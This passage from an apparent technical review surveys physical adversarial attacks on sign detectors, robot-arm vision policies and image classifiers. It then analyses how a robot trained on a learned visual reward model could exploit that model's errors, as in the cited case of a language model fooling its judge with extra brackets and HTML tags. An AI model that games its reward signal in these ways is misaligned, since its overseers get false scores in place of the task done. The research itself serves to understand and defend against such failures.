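| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The first attack worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and this low success rate at close range accounts for much of the fall. The calculation can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB was better at hiding signs than at making them appear when measured per frame, but its calculated success per system was 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing.

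The right-hand column is calculated from the formula, not measured on cars, and the formula assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so failures probably come in clusters. That would make hiding a sign somewhat easier than the formula predicts, and making one appear somewhat harder. The gap can also exceed 50 points. An attack that works perfectly in nine stretches out of ten and fails in the tenth succeeds in 90% of frames but never hides the sign.

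### False signs that look like street art

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the easier task of making a detector report a sign where there is none. Its method, DiffSign, searches the images that a text-to-image generator can make for one that a detector takes for a sign, rather than adjusting pixels one by one. The results resemble posters or graffiti, such as a painted ghost that a detector reports as a stop sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that the DiffSign images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of actual signs.

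Ma and colleagues printed the patterns as posters 60 centimetres wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Across all conditions, the detector identified them as the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. False speed limits worked in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night, but the rate for false stop signs fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night. On two commercial cars, the patterns worked in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each arrangement. The researchers cleared each car's memory between runs so that earlier detections could not inflate this rate.

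The 6.67% for hiding attacks differs from this result in the direction we would expect from the memory, but the studies used different cars and methods, so the comparison is not clean. Ma and colleagues also argue that the memory would turn the night-time rate of 47.8% into complete success for the whole system. This is plausible, but they infer it from earlier findings about other cars, and their own commercial tests were on a sunny afternoon.

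A single detection also has to come early enough to affect what the car does. In a driving simulator, a car stopped for the DiffSign pattern in all ten runs and never stopped for three older patterns. The detector recognized the older patterns only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. In a separate outdoor comparison, SIB's false sign worked only from about 15 metres, while DiffSign's worked from 30.

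When Ma and colleagues removed the word from the generated stop signs, only 19% of people's answers identified a stop sign, but the detector still reported one in 82% of images. Removing shape or colour reduced the detector's rate further, to 62% and 69% respectively. The detector seems to depend less on the lettering that matters most to people than on broad features such as shape and colour, which remain visible to a camera from far away. The researchers say they do not yet understand why their patterns transfer so well between networks.

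### Patches in front of robots

A patch near a robot arm also affects which images the camera captures next, as the mustard bottle's texture did. An attacker who designs a patch from a recording of normal behaviour therefore relies on views that may never occur once the patch is in place.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, made this problem harder by designing each patch from only the beginning of the recording, the first 10 to 40 frames of tasks that could run for 220 to 520 steps. They then left the patch unchanged for the rest of the attempt. They designed it to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm off its smooth path. In simulation with the OpenVLA model, the robot failed in 33% to 83% of attempts with patches designed from 10 frames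 and in 73% to 91% with patches designed from 30, depending on the type of task. These figures include attempts that would have failed anyway. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that OpenVLA fails in 12% to 46% of attempts at the same types of task without a patch.

Wang, Han and colleagues then printed an 18-centimetre patch and placed it in front of a real arm. With 50 attempts per condition, success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The patch always faced an overhead camera, so the unseen views differed mainly in the positions of the arm and the objects. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a printed patch reduced another arm's average success from 72% to 23% over three tasks, in trials that also varied the camera's viewpoint and distance. Retraining the policy to resist such patches raised success to 65%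 with the same patch in view.

Some of this damage may come from having any unfamiliar object in view. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation by placing patches with random content under the objects a robot had to handle. One policy's success rate fell from 95.5% to 62.25% with a random patch and to 32.5% with the best optimized one, so about half of the total fall was not due to optimization. A random patch reduced a second policy's success rate only from 99% to 92.25%, so the effect varies by policy. Wang, Han and colleagues did not test a random patch on their real arm, so it is uncertain how much the optimized pattern contributed.

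A patch may also need to work only briefly to spoil a task. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted an optimized digital patch into a simulated robot's camera images, removed it after a set time, and let the same policy continue from wherever the robot was. After about two seconds of effective attack, the policy completed only 36.2% of a set of long tasks. When the researchers instead added random errors of the same size to the robot's movements, the policy completed 87% to 90%. The patch had evidently caused the robot to move its arm or the objects into positions from which the policy often failed to recover.

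The harm from a patch sometimes ends when the patch is removed. Han and colleagues showed a printed patch to a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze while the patch was in view, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back. The policy could resume because the bread and the basket had stayed where they were when the arm stopped. This was a demonstration, and they gave no success rate for the real arm.

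Making a robot complete a different task is much harder than making it fail, because the patch has to work at every stage. A robot that fails to grasp the attacker's chosen object, for example, cannot go on to place it. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore run the policy repeatedly while designing the patch. After each run, they focus on the stage where the robot got stuck while trying to preserve the earlier stages that worked. In simulation, robots completed the attacker's task more often with this method, across several vision-language-action models. The method requires full access to the policy's parameters and gradients.

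### Combining frames in a reward model

A reward model that scores several frames has to combine them, and the rule it uses affects how long a misleading appearance must last. Suppose the model judges each of ten frames separately, and a failed attempt has a 10% chance of looking successful in any one frame. If these chances are independent, the probability of a false high score is as follows.

| The reward model reports success if | Probability of a false high score |
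|---|---|
| any frame looks successful | 65% |
| the last frame looks successful | 10% |
| at least six frames look successful | 0.015% |
| every frame looks successful | 1 in 10 billion |

The first rule corresponds to making a false sign appear. It applies whenever an attempt ends with full reward as soon as the model first scores a frame as a success. The last rule corresponds to hiding a sign. Averaging the scores falls between the two, because one misleading frame in ten can raise the average by at most a tenth of the scale. If the reward is instead the sum of the scores over an attempt of variable length, the robot gets more reward the longer it holds a misleading pose.

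Assuming that errors in different frames are independent is much less reasonable for a robot than for a car. A car's view of a sign changes as it drives past, but a robot can hold a misleading pose in front of a fixed camera, so that ten frames are nearly identical. Requiring the model to classify all ten as successful would then filter out errors caused by camera noise or a passing glimpse, but would do little against a stable pose that the model misjudges.

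The task also matters. If a robot has to carry a glass without spilling, a reward model might check every frame for water on the table and withhold the reward if it finds any. After a spill, the robot would get a false high score only if the water stayed out of view or otherwise undetected in every later frame. One clear view of the spill is enough to prevent the error, much as a car that remembers stop signs needs to detect a sign only once.

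A model that takes a whole video as input has no such explicit rule. It learns how much weight to give each moment, and it may treat a brief success at the end differently from the same images in the middle. An engineer therefore cannot infer its score for a video from its score for a single frame, and would have to measure the effect, for example by inserting a misleading pose at different points in a failed attempt and varying how long it lasts.

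## Fooling a classifier by moving an object and nothing else

A robot arm usually can't print anything, but it can move and turn objects. The closest physical attacks change only an object's pose (its position and orientation) and leave its appearance alone. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Strike (with) a Pose* that changing the pose was enough to make a standard classifier mislabel familiar objects.

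### Random poses

The researchers bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, each matching an ImageNet category. Twenty were vehicles, and most of the others were roadside objects such as a traffic light and a park bench. The classifier was Inception v3, the same network that classified the printed turtle as a rifle. It labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when the objects stood upright at ordinary distances, so poor rendering does not explain the misclassifications.

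An object's pose consists of three numbers for its position and three angles, which are yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tilting sideways). Alcorn and colleagues drew three million random poses for each object, a million under each of three lighting conditions. The angles could take any value, and the object's centre could lie anywhere in the frame. For the median object, Inception v3 labelled only 3.09% of the pictures correctly, and lighting made little difference.

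The rate varied with the object's shape, from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella. In a separate test on balls, the network mislabelled three soccer balls only 4% to 5% of the time. It mislabelled a volleyball and a ping-pong ball about half the time, but often with a reasonable label such as "golf ball". Rotating a ball barely changes its outline, which limits what a pose attack can do.

To see how far an object had to move to fool the classifier, the researchers started from 100 correctly labelled poses per object and changed one of the six numbers at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives medians.

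| Number changed | Share of new values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% change in apparent size |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

The right-hand column gives the nearest error among 100 tries, so it doesn't show that any ten-degree turn fools the network. The starting poses also came from the random sample, so many of them may already have been close to failure. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) turned objects ten degrees either way from upright, and five other classifiers still labelled between 91% and 100% of them correctly.

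The 3% figure also depends on which poses the researchers sampled. Many were extreme, such as a bus upside down or too close to fit in the frame. The ordinary views came from four, six and eight units away, but the random depths spanned 28 units. Most random poses therefore made the object look smaller than it did in any ordinary view. A robot working at a table would produce few such pictures.

The poses that fooled Inception v3 also fooled other networks. Alcorn and colleagues tested two more ImageNet classifiers on poses that Inception v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. The results for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, are more informative. YOLOv3 failed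 on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception v3, but on only 19% of a sample of poses that Inception v3 had labelled correctly.

### Reaching one particular label

These errors were untargeted, so most of them would be useless to a policy. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception v3 on only 10.1% of the transferred poses, and ResNet-50 did so on 27.7%. Inception v3's typical confidence was also lower when it was wrong (21%) than when it was right (41%).

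But three million tries per object also turned up many confident errors. Across all 30 objects, Inception v3 gave 990 of its 1,000 possible labels at least once. The median object received 240 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence. For that object, a wrong label picked at random had roughly a one in four chance of appearing with that confidence in at least one sampled pose. A robot could have better odds of finding a failure that its learned reward scores as a success, since a failed attempt at a task usually looks more like a success than a bus looks like most of the things in ImageNet.

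Alcorn and colleagues ran targeted attacks separately. Write q for the six numbers, R(q) for the rendered picture and f_target for the network's confidence in the chosen label. The attack looks for

q* = argmax over q of f_target(R(q)).

They compared three ways of searching, each starting from the best of 300 random poses and running for 100 steps. Random search drew a new pose at every step. The finite-difference method nudged each number slightly up and down, measured how the loss L (which falls as confidence in the target rises) changed, and moved the object in the direction that reduced it:

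∂L/∂qᵢ ≈ [L(qᵢ + h/2) − L(qᵢ − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001

The third method calculated the gradient directly, using a renderer built to supply one.

| Search method | Searches that reached the target label | Confidence in the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 29% |
| Finite differences | 92% | 41% |
| Gradient from the renderer | 32% | 22% |

Finite differences worked best because they gave the search a usable direction with a manageable amount of computation. With so few numbers to adjust, the researchers could estimate the gradient using an ordinary renderer, which was fast and produced good pictures. The special renderer's gradients were approximate and noisy. Its pictures and lighting also differed somewhat from the ordinary renderer's, so its 32% is not strictly comparable with the other two rates.

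Some of the lead that finite differences had over random search may come from using more pictures. The researchers stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, which made nine numbers to adjust and required 18 pictures per step. Finite differences therefore used about 1,800 pictures after the starting pose, compared with 100 for random search.

The targets were also favourable, because for each object they were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often. The 92% therefore does not apply to an arbitrary label. The winning method would also be hard to copy with a real arm, because it uses nudges of 0.001 radians (about a twentieth of a degree), and camera noise could easily hide their effect on the score.

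### Adversarial viewpoints

Moving a camera around an object changes the picture much as turning the object does. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) searched for camera positions that fool a classifier, within a range where people could still recognize the object. They photographed each object from 100 viewpoints, fitted a neural radiance field to the photographs, and used it to render the views in between.

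A person holding a camera cannot hit an exact viewpoint, so Dong and colleagues looked for a whole region of misleading ones. If v is the camera's six-number pose, y the correct label and p(v) a probability distribution over poses, the method solves

maximize over p: E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ H(p), with v drawn from p.

The first term is the classifier's average loss, which is high when its predictions are poor. H is the entropy of p, which measures how spread out p is, and λ sets the weight given to that spread. EOT also averages over viewpoints, but its attacker has to accept whatever viewpoints occur, while here the attacker chooses them and needs only a region wide enough to allow for errors in aiming.

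The search needs no gradient from the classifier or the renderer. Each round, it draws 50 viewpoints from a distribution, measures the classifier's loss on each, and shifts the distribution towards the viewpoints with the highest loss. A hundred rounds take about 5,000 pictures. Policy-gradient algorithms in reinforcement learning estimate their updates with essentially the same formula; here the viewpoint is the action and the classifier's loss is the reward.

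In tests on 100 3D models, ResNet-50 erred on 54% of random viewpoints within the permitted range, a much lower rate than Inception v3's on the unrestricted poses of 2018. ResNet-50's error rate was 89% on viewpoints drawn from the optimized distribution. That distribution was fairly wide, with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees in yaw and 7 degrees in the camera's tilt. Without the entropy term, the standard deviation in yaw fell to under 5 degrees, while the error rate rose only to 92%. Misleading viewpoints evidently cover broad regions, so many of these errors should still occur when the object is moved imprecisely.

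Dong and colleagues then filmed eight real objects from around the viewpoints their search had found. ResNet-50 mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of them. It labelled the eighth, an orange, correctly every time, in line with the earlier results on soccer balls. Some wrong labels also stayed the same when the angle changed slightly. For example, several photographs of a school bus were all labelled "harmonica". But the search accepted any wrong label, so it did not test whether an attacker could have chosen "harmonica" in advance.

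The researchers collected 10,000 of these misleading views to compare classifiers. Most of the 40 classifiers labelled 70% to 80% of ordinary views correctly, but none got more than 50% of the misleading views right.

### Current vision-language models

Unusual poses fool networks partly because people photograph most things from a few familiar angles. Alcorn and colleagues added misleading poses of 30 objects to AlexNet's training data, and its error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. It still made errors 89% of the time on seven new objects from the same categories, which they suspected was because 30 objects were too few. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) later trained classifiers on a more varied set of misleading viewpoints and reported significant improvements.

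Newer networks also improved without special training on poses. Ollikka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a large classifier called EfficientNet mislabelled only 14.5% of random poses. In their own test, they showed rotated objects to people and models and offered two possible labels, so guessing would score 50%. About half the rotated pictures had fooled EfficientNet.

| Viewer | Correct on rotated objects |
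|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |

A search for the worst view still found serious weaknesses in that generation. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, optimized the rotation, position and size of objects in photographs. GPT-4o's performance at describing the resulting images and answering questions about them fell by nearly half. Generative models redrew the objects in their new poses, so flaws in the images might explain some of the drop, although the method penalized unnatural ones.

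By 2026, the leading models had few problems with rotated photographs. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked models whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognized 99% of the rotated photographs, but only 85% of the rotated sketches and 70% of the rotated characters from a collection of 50 scripts. The model seems to rely on recognizing the object, which helps less when the picture contains little beyond a shape. The test rotated flat pictures, so it never showed an object from a new side.

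Many rewards depend on judging how an object is oriented, for instance when a robot has to stand a bottle upright, and this is a different skill from naming the object. Tasnim and Nichols (2026) found 24 vision-language models close to random guessing on questions about orientation. *VISTA* (2026) tested an easier task, picking out the front of a household appliance or one of its parts from six views. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 93% of cases and GPT-4o in 56%. Larger changes of viewpoint remain difficult. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), a test of spatial memory, GPT-5.6 Luna was always right when the viewpoint stayed the same but only 35% of the time after a 45-degree shift, compared with 90% for people.

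*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the test most like a reward model's job. It gave models a demonstration of a robot task and one picture from another moment, and asked how much of the task was complete. When the picture came from a different camera, GPT-5's error rose from 14.6 to 20.5, where zero is perfect, though it still put the stages of a task in order just as well. The error of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, rose from 21.4 to 45.7. These errors include both scores that were too high and scores that were too low, so the share that would have rewarded a failure is unknown.

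None of these 2026 tests searched for a model's worst viewpoint, so their error rates can't be compared with the 2022 or 2024 error rates under attack. They do show that 3% no longer fairly describes how well networks recognize objects in odd poses. The remaining weakness may also be fixable. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that a network trained on many views of each scene matched people at telling 3D shapes apart. The network scored 83% and people scored 79%, after adjustment for guessing. A network trained on single images scored 28.5%.

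However, more training cannot recover information that a view leaves out. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) describes "accidental" viewpoints, such as one from which a model mistook a dresser for a book. The networks in that study largely agreed on which viewpoints were accidental, which suggests that the views themselves were ambiguous. A robot could exploit such a view even if its reward model recognized objects as well as a person does.

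### Texture and pose as action spaces

A texture attack changes thousands of numbers slightly, while a pose attack changes six numbers by a lot. The difference matters because small changes add up. If a network's score responds to the i-th number with weight wᵢ, and the attacker may change each of n numbers by at most ε, the score can rise by about

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

This sum can be large over 150,528 pixel values, even when every term is tiny. A small movement of the object changes only six numbers, so it usually has little effect unless the network was already close to an error. The attacker has to move the object a long way, to where the network behaves quite differently and this approximation no longer holds.

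An attacker who can print a texture on an object therefore has much more control over which wrong label the classifier gives than one who can only move the object. Textures optimized with EOT produced randomly chosen labels in 83% of simulated views. The 92% for pose is not comparable, because it is the share of searches that found a single working pose, for labels already known to be reachable. If no pose of a bus makes the network label it a teapot, a longer search will not help.

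Poses are easier to search than textures. Estimating a gradient by changing one number slightly at a time takes 18 pictures for a pose and about 300,000 for a small colour image. Attackers who optimize textures usually avoid taking so many pictures by using the network's own gradients, which a robot does not have.

A robot arm has less freedom to pose a single object than the pose experiments had. A box left on a table rests on one of its six faces, so the arm can choose only the face, two position coordinates and one angle of rotation. It can tilt the box freely while holding it, but then the gripper covers part of the view. However, an arm can also arrange several objects, put one in front of another, move itself into view and vary all of this over time. The pose experiments tested none of this, so their success rates are neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a robot could do.

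## Why noise removes some reward-model errors and leaves others

Training algorithms respond to average scores, so noise affects which reward-model errors a policy learns to exploit. If a misleading pose works only at one exact angle, a robot may score high with it once and then low on most later tries, because its movements and the viewing conditions vary slightly. Errors that span a broad range of viewpoints, such as those Dong and colleagues found, are much less fragile.

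### Two averages over viewing conditions

EOT and reinforcement learning on a learned reward both maximize an average over the transformation distribution T. For EOT, the average is

E[ log P(y* | t(m)) ], with t drawn from T,

minus a penalty for visible change. For reinforcement learning, it is

E[ r(t(s(a))) ], with a drawn from π and t from T.

An attacker includes this average deliberately, but a robot that trains in front of a real camera gets a similar one automatically, because the algorithm reinforces actions that score well across many slightly different attempts. Ordinary training in a noisy world should therefore favour reward-model errors that survive noise. This conclusion is derived from the two formulas, and Athalye and colleagues do not report it.

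The policy's average also covers small variations in its own movements. The robot samples real viewing conditions, whereas an attacker using EOT has to simulate them.

In another respect, reinforcement learning requires less robustness than EOT. Suppose an unreliable pose scores 0.9 in 80% of views and 0.01 in the rest, while a steady pose scores 0.6 in every view. The unreliable pose has the higher average score, 0.72 against 0.60. But EOT averages logarithms, which penalize very low values heavily, so the steady pose ranks higher under EOT (−0.5 against −1.0). A policy trained on the plain score can therefore learn to exploit an error that fails in a fifth of all views.

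Engineers sometimes widen T on purpose through domain randomization, varying the properties of a simulator during training so that the policy also works outside it. *Distilled Domain Randomization* (2021) lists masses, friction, time delays and camera properties among the properties that can vary, and *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) adds the appearance of surfaces. In both, the objective is the expected reward over the distribution of simulators, which prevents the policy from fitting one of them too closely. If the reward comes from a network that looks at the randomized images, the same procedure also selects for exploits that work under many conditions. This does not happen when the simulator calculates the reward from the true positions of the objects, because changing the camera then does not affect the score.

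### A narrow peak and a wide plateau

An example shows how much the width of an error matters. Suppose a robot's only action is to choose where to stop its gripper on a line of length 10. Motor noise shifts the stopping point by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward model scores every stopping point zero except those in three regions, and the robot does the task in only one of them.

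| Region | Score inside | Half-width | Average score when aiming at the centre | Chance that 100 random tries hit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False peak | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 18% |
| False plateau | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 99.8% |
| True success | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 99.8% |

If a region has score h and half-width w, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the average score at its centre is

h × [2Φ(w/σ) − 1],

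where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. The expression in brackets is the probability that the noise leaves the gripper inside the region. For the false peak it is only 8%, because the peak's half-width is a tenth of the standard deviation. The last column assumes that the robot spreads its tries evenly along the line. The peak covers 0.2% of the line, so 100 tries hit it at least once with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

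Noise makes the false peak nearly worthless, even to a robot that finds it, but barely affects the false plateau. The plateau scores higher than doing the task, and a robot is almost certain to find it within 100 tries, so an algorithm that compares average scores will settle on it.

Whether an error counts as narrow depends on the amount of noise. If the standard deviation were below about 0.006, the false peak would have the highest average of the three. At the original standard deviation of 0.1, a false region that scores 1.0 would have a higher average than true success if its half-width exceeded about 0.13.

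More noise does not solve the problem. If the standard deviation rises to 0.3, the averages fall to 0.61 for the false plateau and 0.55 for true success, so the plateau still scores higher. Noise can even make the problem worse when the task requires precision, as in pushing a plug into a socket. Suppose true success scores 1.0 but has a half-width of only 0.05. At the original noise level, it scores 0.38 on average. A false plateau with a score of only 0.5 but a half-width of 0.3 averages about 0.50, which is higher.

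The plateau is easy to find partly because the robot controls only one number. If it controlled seven, and the score depended on all seven being within 0.3 of particular values, about one random try in 360 million would succeed. Noise would not remove the plateau, which would still score 0.88 on average, but random search would almost never find it. If only two of the seven numbers mattered, 100 tries would find it about 30% of the time. Real policies also start from already trained behaviour, so they may begin close to some errors and far from others.

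An error can also be wide in one direction and narrow in another. When a gripper blocks the camera's view of an object, the resulting error may persist if the gripper moves by a centimetre, but would probably disappear if the camera moved by half a metre. Motor noise would not remove this error, but varying the camera's position between attempts might.

### Noise in training algorithms

Robots often vary their actions deliberately to find out what works. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed how this exploration noise changes what a policy learns. Let Q(z) be the total reward that follows from taking action z. If a policy aims at action μ and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ², the algorithm in effect climbs a smoothed version of Q:

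L(μ, σ²) = ∫ Q(z) φ(z − μ; σ²) dz,

where φ is the bell curve of the noise. They proved that L obeys the equation for heat spreading through a material, with the variance in place of time. Small hot spots fade quickly, while large warm areas last. In one dimension, a ripple of wavelength ℓ keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²) of its height. With σ = 0.1, this is less than 1% for a wavelength of 0.2 and 87% for a wavelength of 1.2.

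The same smoothing can remove correct behaviour. In one simulation, a drone had to balance on two propellers, which it can do only if both push equally hard, so the reward has a sharp spike at the best policy. Even when Wang and colleagues started training from that policy, the reward dropped after one epoch and never recovered. Exploration noise had smoothed out the spike so much that the algorithm could not detect it.

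Too little exploration noise can also make training unstable. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand, and training was stable at noise levels of 0.05 and 0.5 but not at 0.005 or 5. At 0.005, the reward was still too jagged to give the algorithm a reliable direction to follow.

Exploration noise tends to shrink during training because robots usually need to act consistently once they have learned a task. As the noise shrinks, it smooths the learned reward less, and policies close enough to find narrow peaks can exploit them again. Motor and camera noise remain, so they set a more lasting limit on how narrow an exploitable error can be.

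Training favours robustness only to the kinds of variation it includes. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, studied evolution strategies, which randomly vary the weights of the policy network and move towards the variations that earn the most reward. In a two-dimensional test where the reward rose along a narrowing path, the method got stuck partway when the variation was large, because too many samples fell off the path. With little variation, it got further. Among networks that had learned to make a simulated humanoid walk, those trained with evolution strategies withstood random changes to their weights much better than those trained with a standard policy-gradient method, which varies actions instead of weights.

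Averaging can also produce a policy that scores well with noise but badly without it. In another of their tests, the reward formed a ring around a hole where it was zero. When the variation was large, evolution strategies settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the random samples around that point landed on the ring.

Recent work on language models suggests that narrow errors cause real damage where training does not already filter them out. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often involves sharp peaks in the reward. They subtract a penalty from the objective that grows with the steepness of the expected reward J as the policy's weights φ change:

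maximize over φ: J(φ) − γ ‖∇J(φ)‖²

The number γ sets the strength of the steepness penalty, which steers training towards flatter regions. In one experiment, a small language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems while another language model judged its answers. Without a penalty, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy instead rose to 55.5% with a standard penalty for departing from the original model, and to 67.8% with the steepness penalty. An even smaller model, trained without a penalty, learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and new HTML tags.

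Ackermann and colleagues assume that true quality changes gradually, so if the reward model gives very different scores to two nearly identical actions, at least one score must be wrong. This assumption often fails in robotics. Moving a cup one centimetre further over the edge of a table can make it fall, so a sharp change in reward may be correct. The argument also gives no reason to distrust a wide region where the reward model is consistently wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour such regions and even cause reward hacking, though they did not observe this in their experiments.

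### Wide errors in an accurate reward model

A test can miss an error that covers many possible actions, because an error affects the average test result only in proportion to how often it appears in the test data. In the example of the line, the false plateau covers 6% of all stopping points. If an engineer tested the reward model on stopping points spread evenly along the line, the plateau would add 0.054 to its average error. If the engineer instead used demonstrations and ordinary failures, and only one in a thousand ended on the plateau, the plateau would add 0.0009. A test on 1,000 such attempts would have a 37% chance of including none that ended there.

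Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Let D be the distribution of states and actions in the reward model's training data. A policy's regret is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call D safe, for an error limit ε and a regret limit L, if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with an average error of at most ε on D has a regret below L.

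If D gives every combination of state and action a positive probability, a small enough ε makes D safe. The reward model is then close enough to the true reward everywhere that both have the same best policies. But the required ε depends on how often the rarest combination appears in the data. A robot with a camera can encounter an enormous number of combinations, so the necessary accuracy can't be achieved in practice.

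For any fixed ε, many distributions are unsafe. A distribution D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and D gives very little probability to the states and actions that policy visits. The proof constructs a reward model that gives very high rewards along the bad policy's path and is correct everywhere else. The average error stays below ε because the data rarely include that path, yet the bad policy is optimal for the reward model. The construction doesn't require the path to be narrow, so a robot could have thousands of slightly different ways to follow it, all of them rare in the data.

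Collecting better data may not be enough. If many bad policies visit completely separate states and actions, no data distribution can cover them all well. With 1,000 such policies, at least one must receive no more than 0.1% of the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that with enough of them, every distribution is unsafe. They also prove that a standard safeguard, a penalty for departing from a reference policy, does not remove the problem in general, because training can still select a bad policy if the data cover it thinly enough.

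These worst-case results prove that a reward model can have low average error and still be dangerous, but not that training is likely to produce one like that. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. Still, the theorem rules out the common inference that a low error rate on test footage is enough to justify training a policy on the reward model. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a robot learned to open the wrong drawer, which is a plausible example of a wide error because many slightly different pulls will open the same drawer.

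Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, calculated how strongly optimization concentrates on rare errors. In their model, a language model produces a good answer with probability 1 − p and one of K bad answers with probability p. A good answer deserves a score of 0 and gets it. A bad answer deserves −1, but the judge gives it a positive score γ. After training with strength β, the probability of a bad answer is

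p e^(βγ) / (1 − p + p e^(βγ)).

If p is 0.001 and γ is 1, the judge's mean squared error on typical answers is only 0.004. Training with β = 5 raises the share of bad answers from 0.1% to 13%, and β = 10 raises it to 96%. The judge's measured accuracy on the original model's answers is the same in both cases, but its usefulness as a reward depends on how strongly training optimizes for its scores.

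They also examined which answers people should check before training begins. Suppose there are 100 different bad answers and each check corrects the score of only the answer checked. By their formulas, if optimization is strong enough, about 71,000 checks of typical answers would still leave many bad answers uncorrected with at least 95% probability. About 1,500 checks would be enough if the answers came from what they call the envelope, a distribution that gives extra weight to rare answers that a trained model might come to favour if the judge is wrong. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, corrections based on envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while corrections based on typical samples did not. For a robot, the equivalent would be to check attempts that a policy might learn to prefer, as well as those it currently makes.

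### Adding noise to the reward model's input

Engineers could also add noise to the images before the reward model scores them. Training a network on noisy images does not guarantee robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that networks trained this way still made many errors on noisy versions of most test images. Randomized smoothing also adds noise when the network makes a decision, and it gives a proven bound on how much an image can change without changing the result.

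Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To label an image x, they add different random noise to many copies, classify each copy, and take the most common answer:

g(x) = the label c that maximizes P( f(x + η) = c ), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here N(0, σ²I) means independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the next most common with probability p_B. Then g gives the same label to every image within a straight-line distance

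R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used above. R is called the certified radius. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Shifting the image by a distance d also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. Some copies may cross into the region where f gives the other label. The most damaging case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, which reduces the probability of the original label to

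Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ ).

This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.64. The proof makes no assumption about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high confidence, not certainty.

The radius is small compared with the changes a robot can make. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and moving an object changes 6,000 of them by 0.3 each. In a colour image, these values could come from a patch of 2,000 pixels, or a square about 45 pixels wide. The distance between the two images is

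0.3 × √6,000 ≈ 23,

which is 36 times the certified radius. To cover that distance with the same probabilities, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 18, which would completely bury an image whose values lie between 0 and 1.

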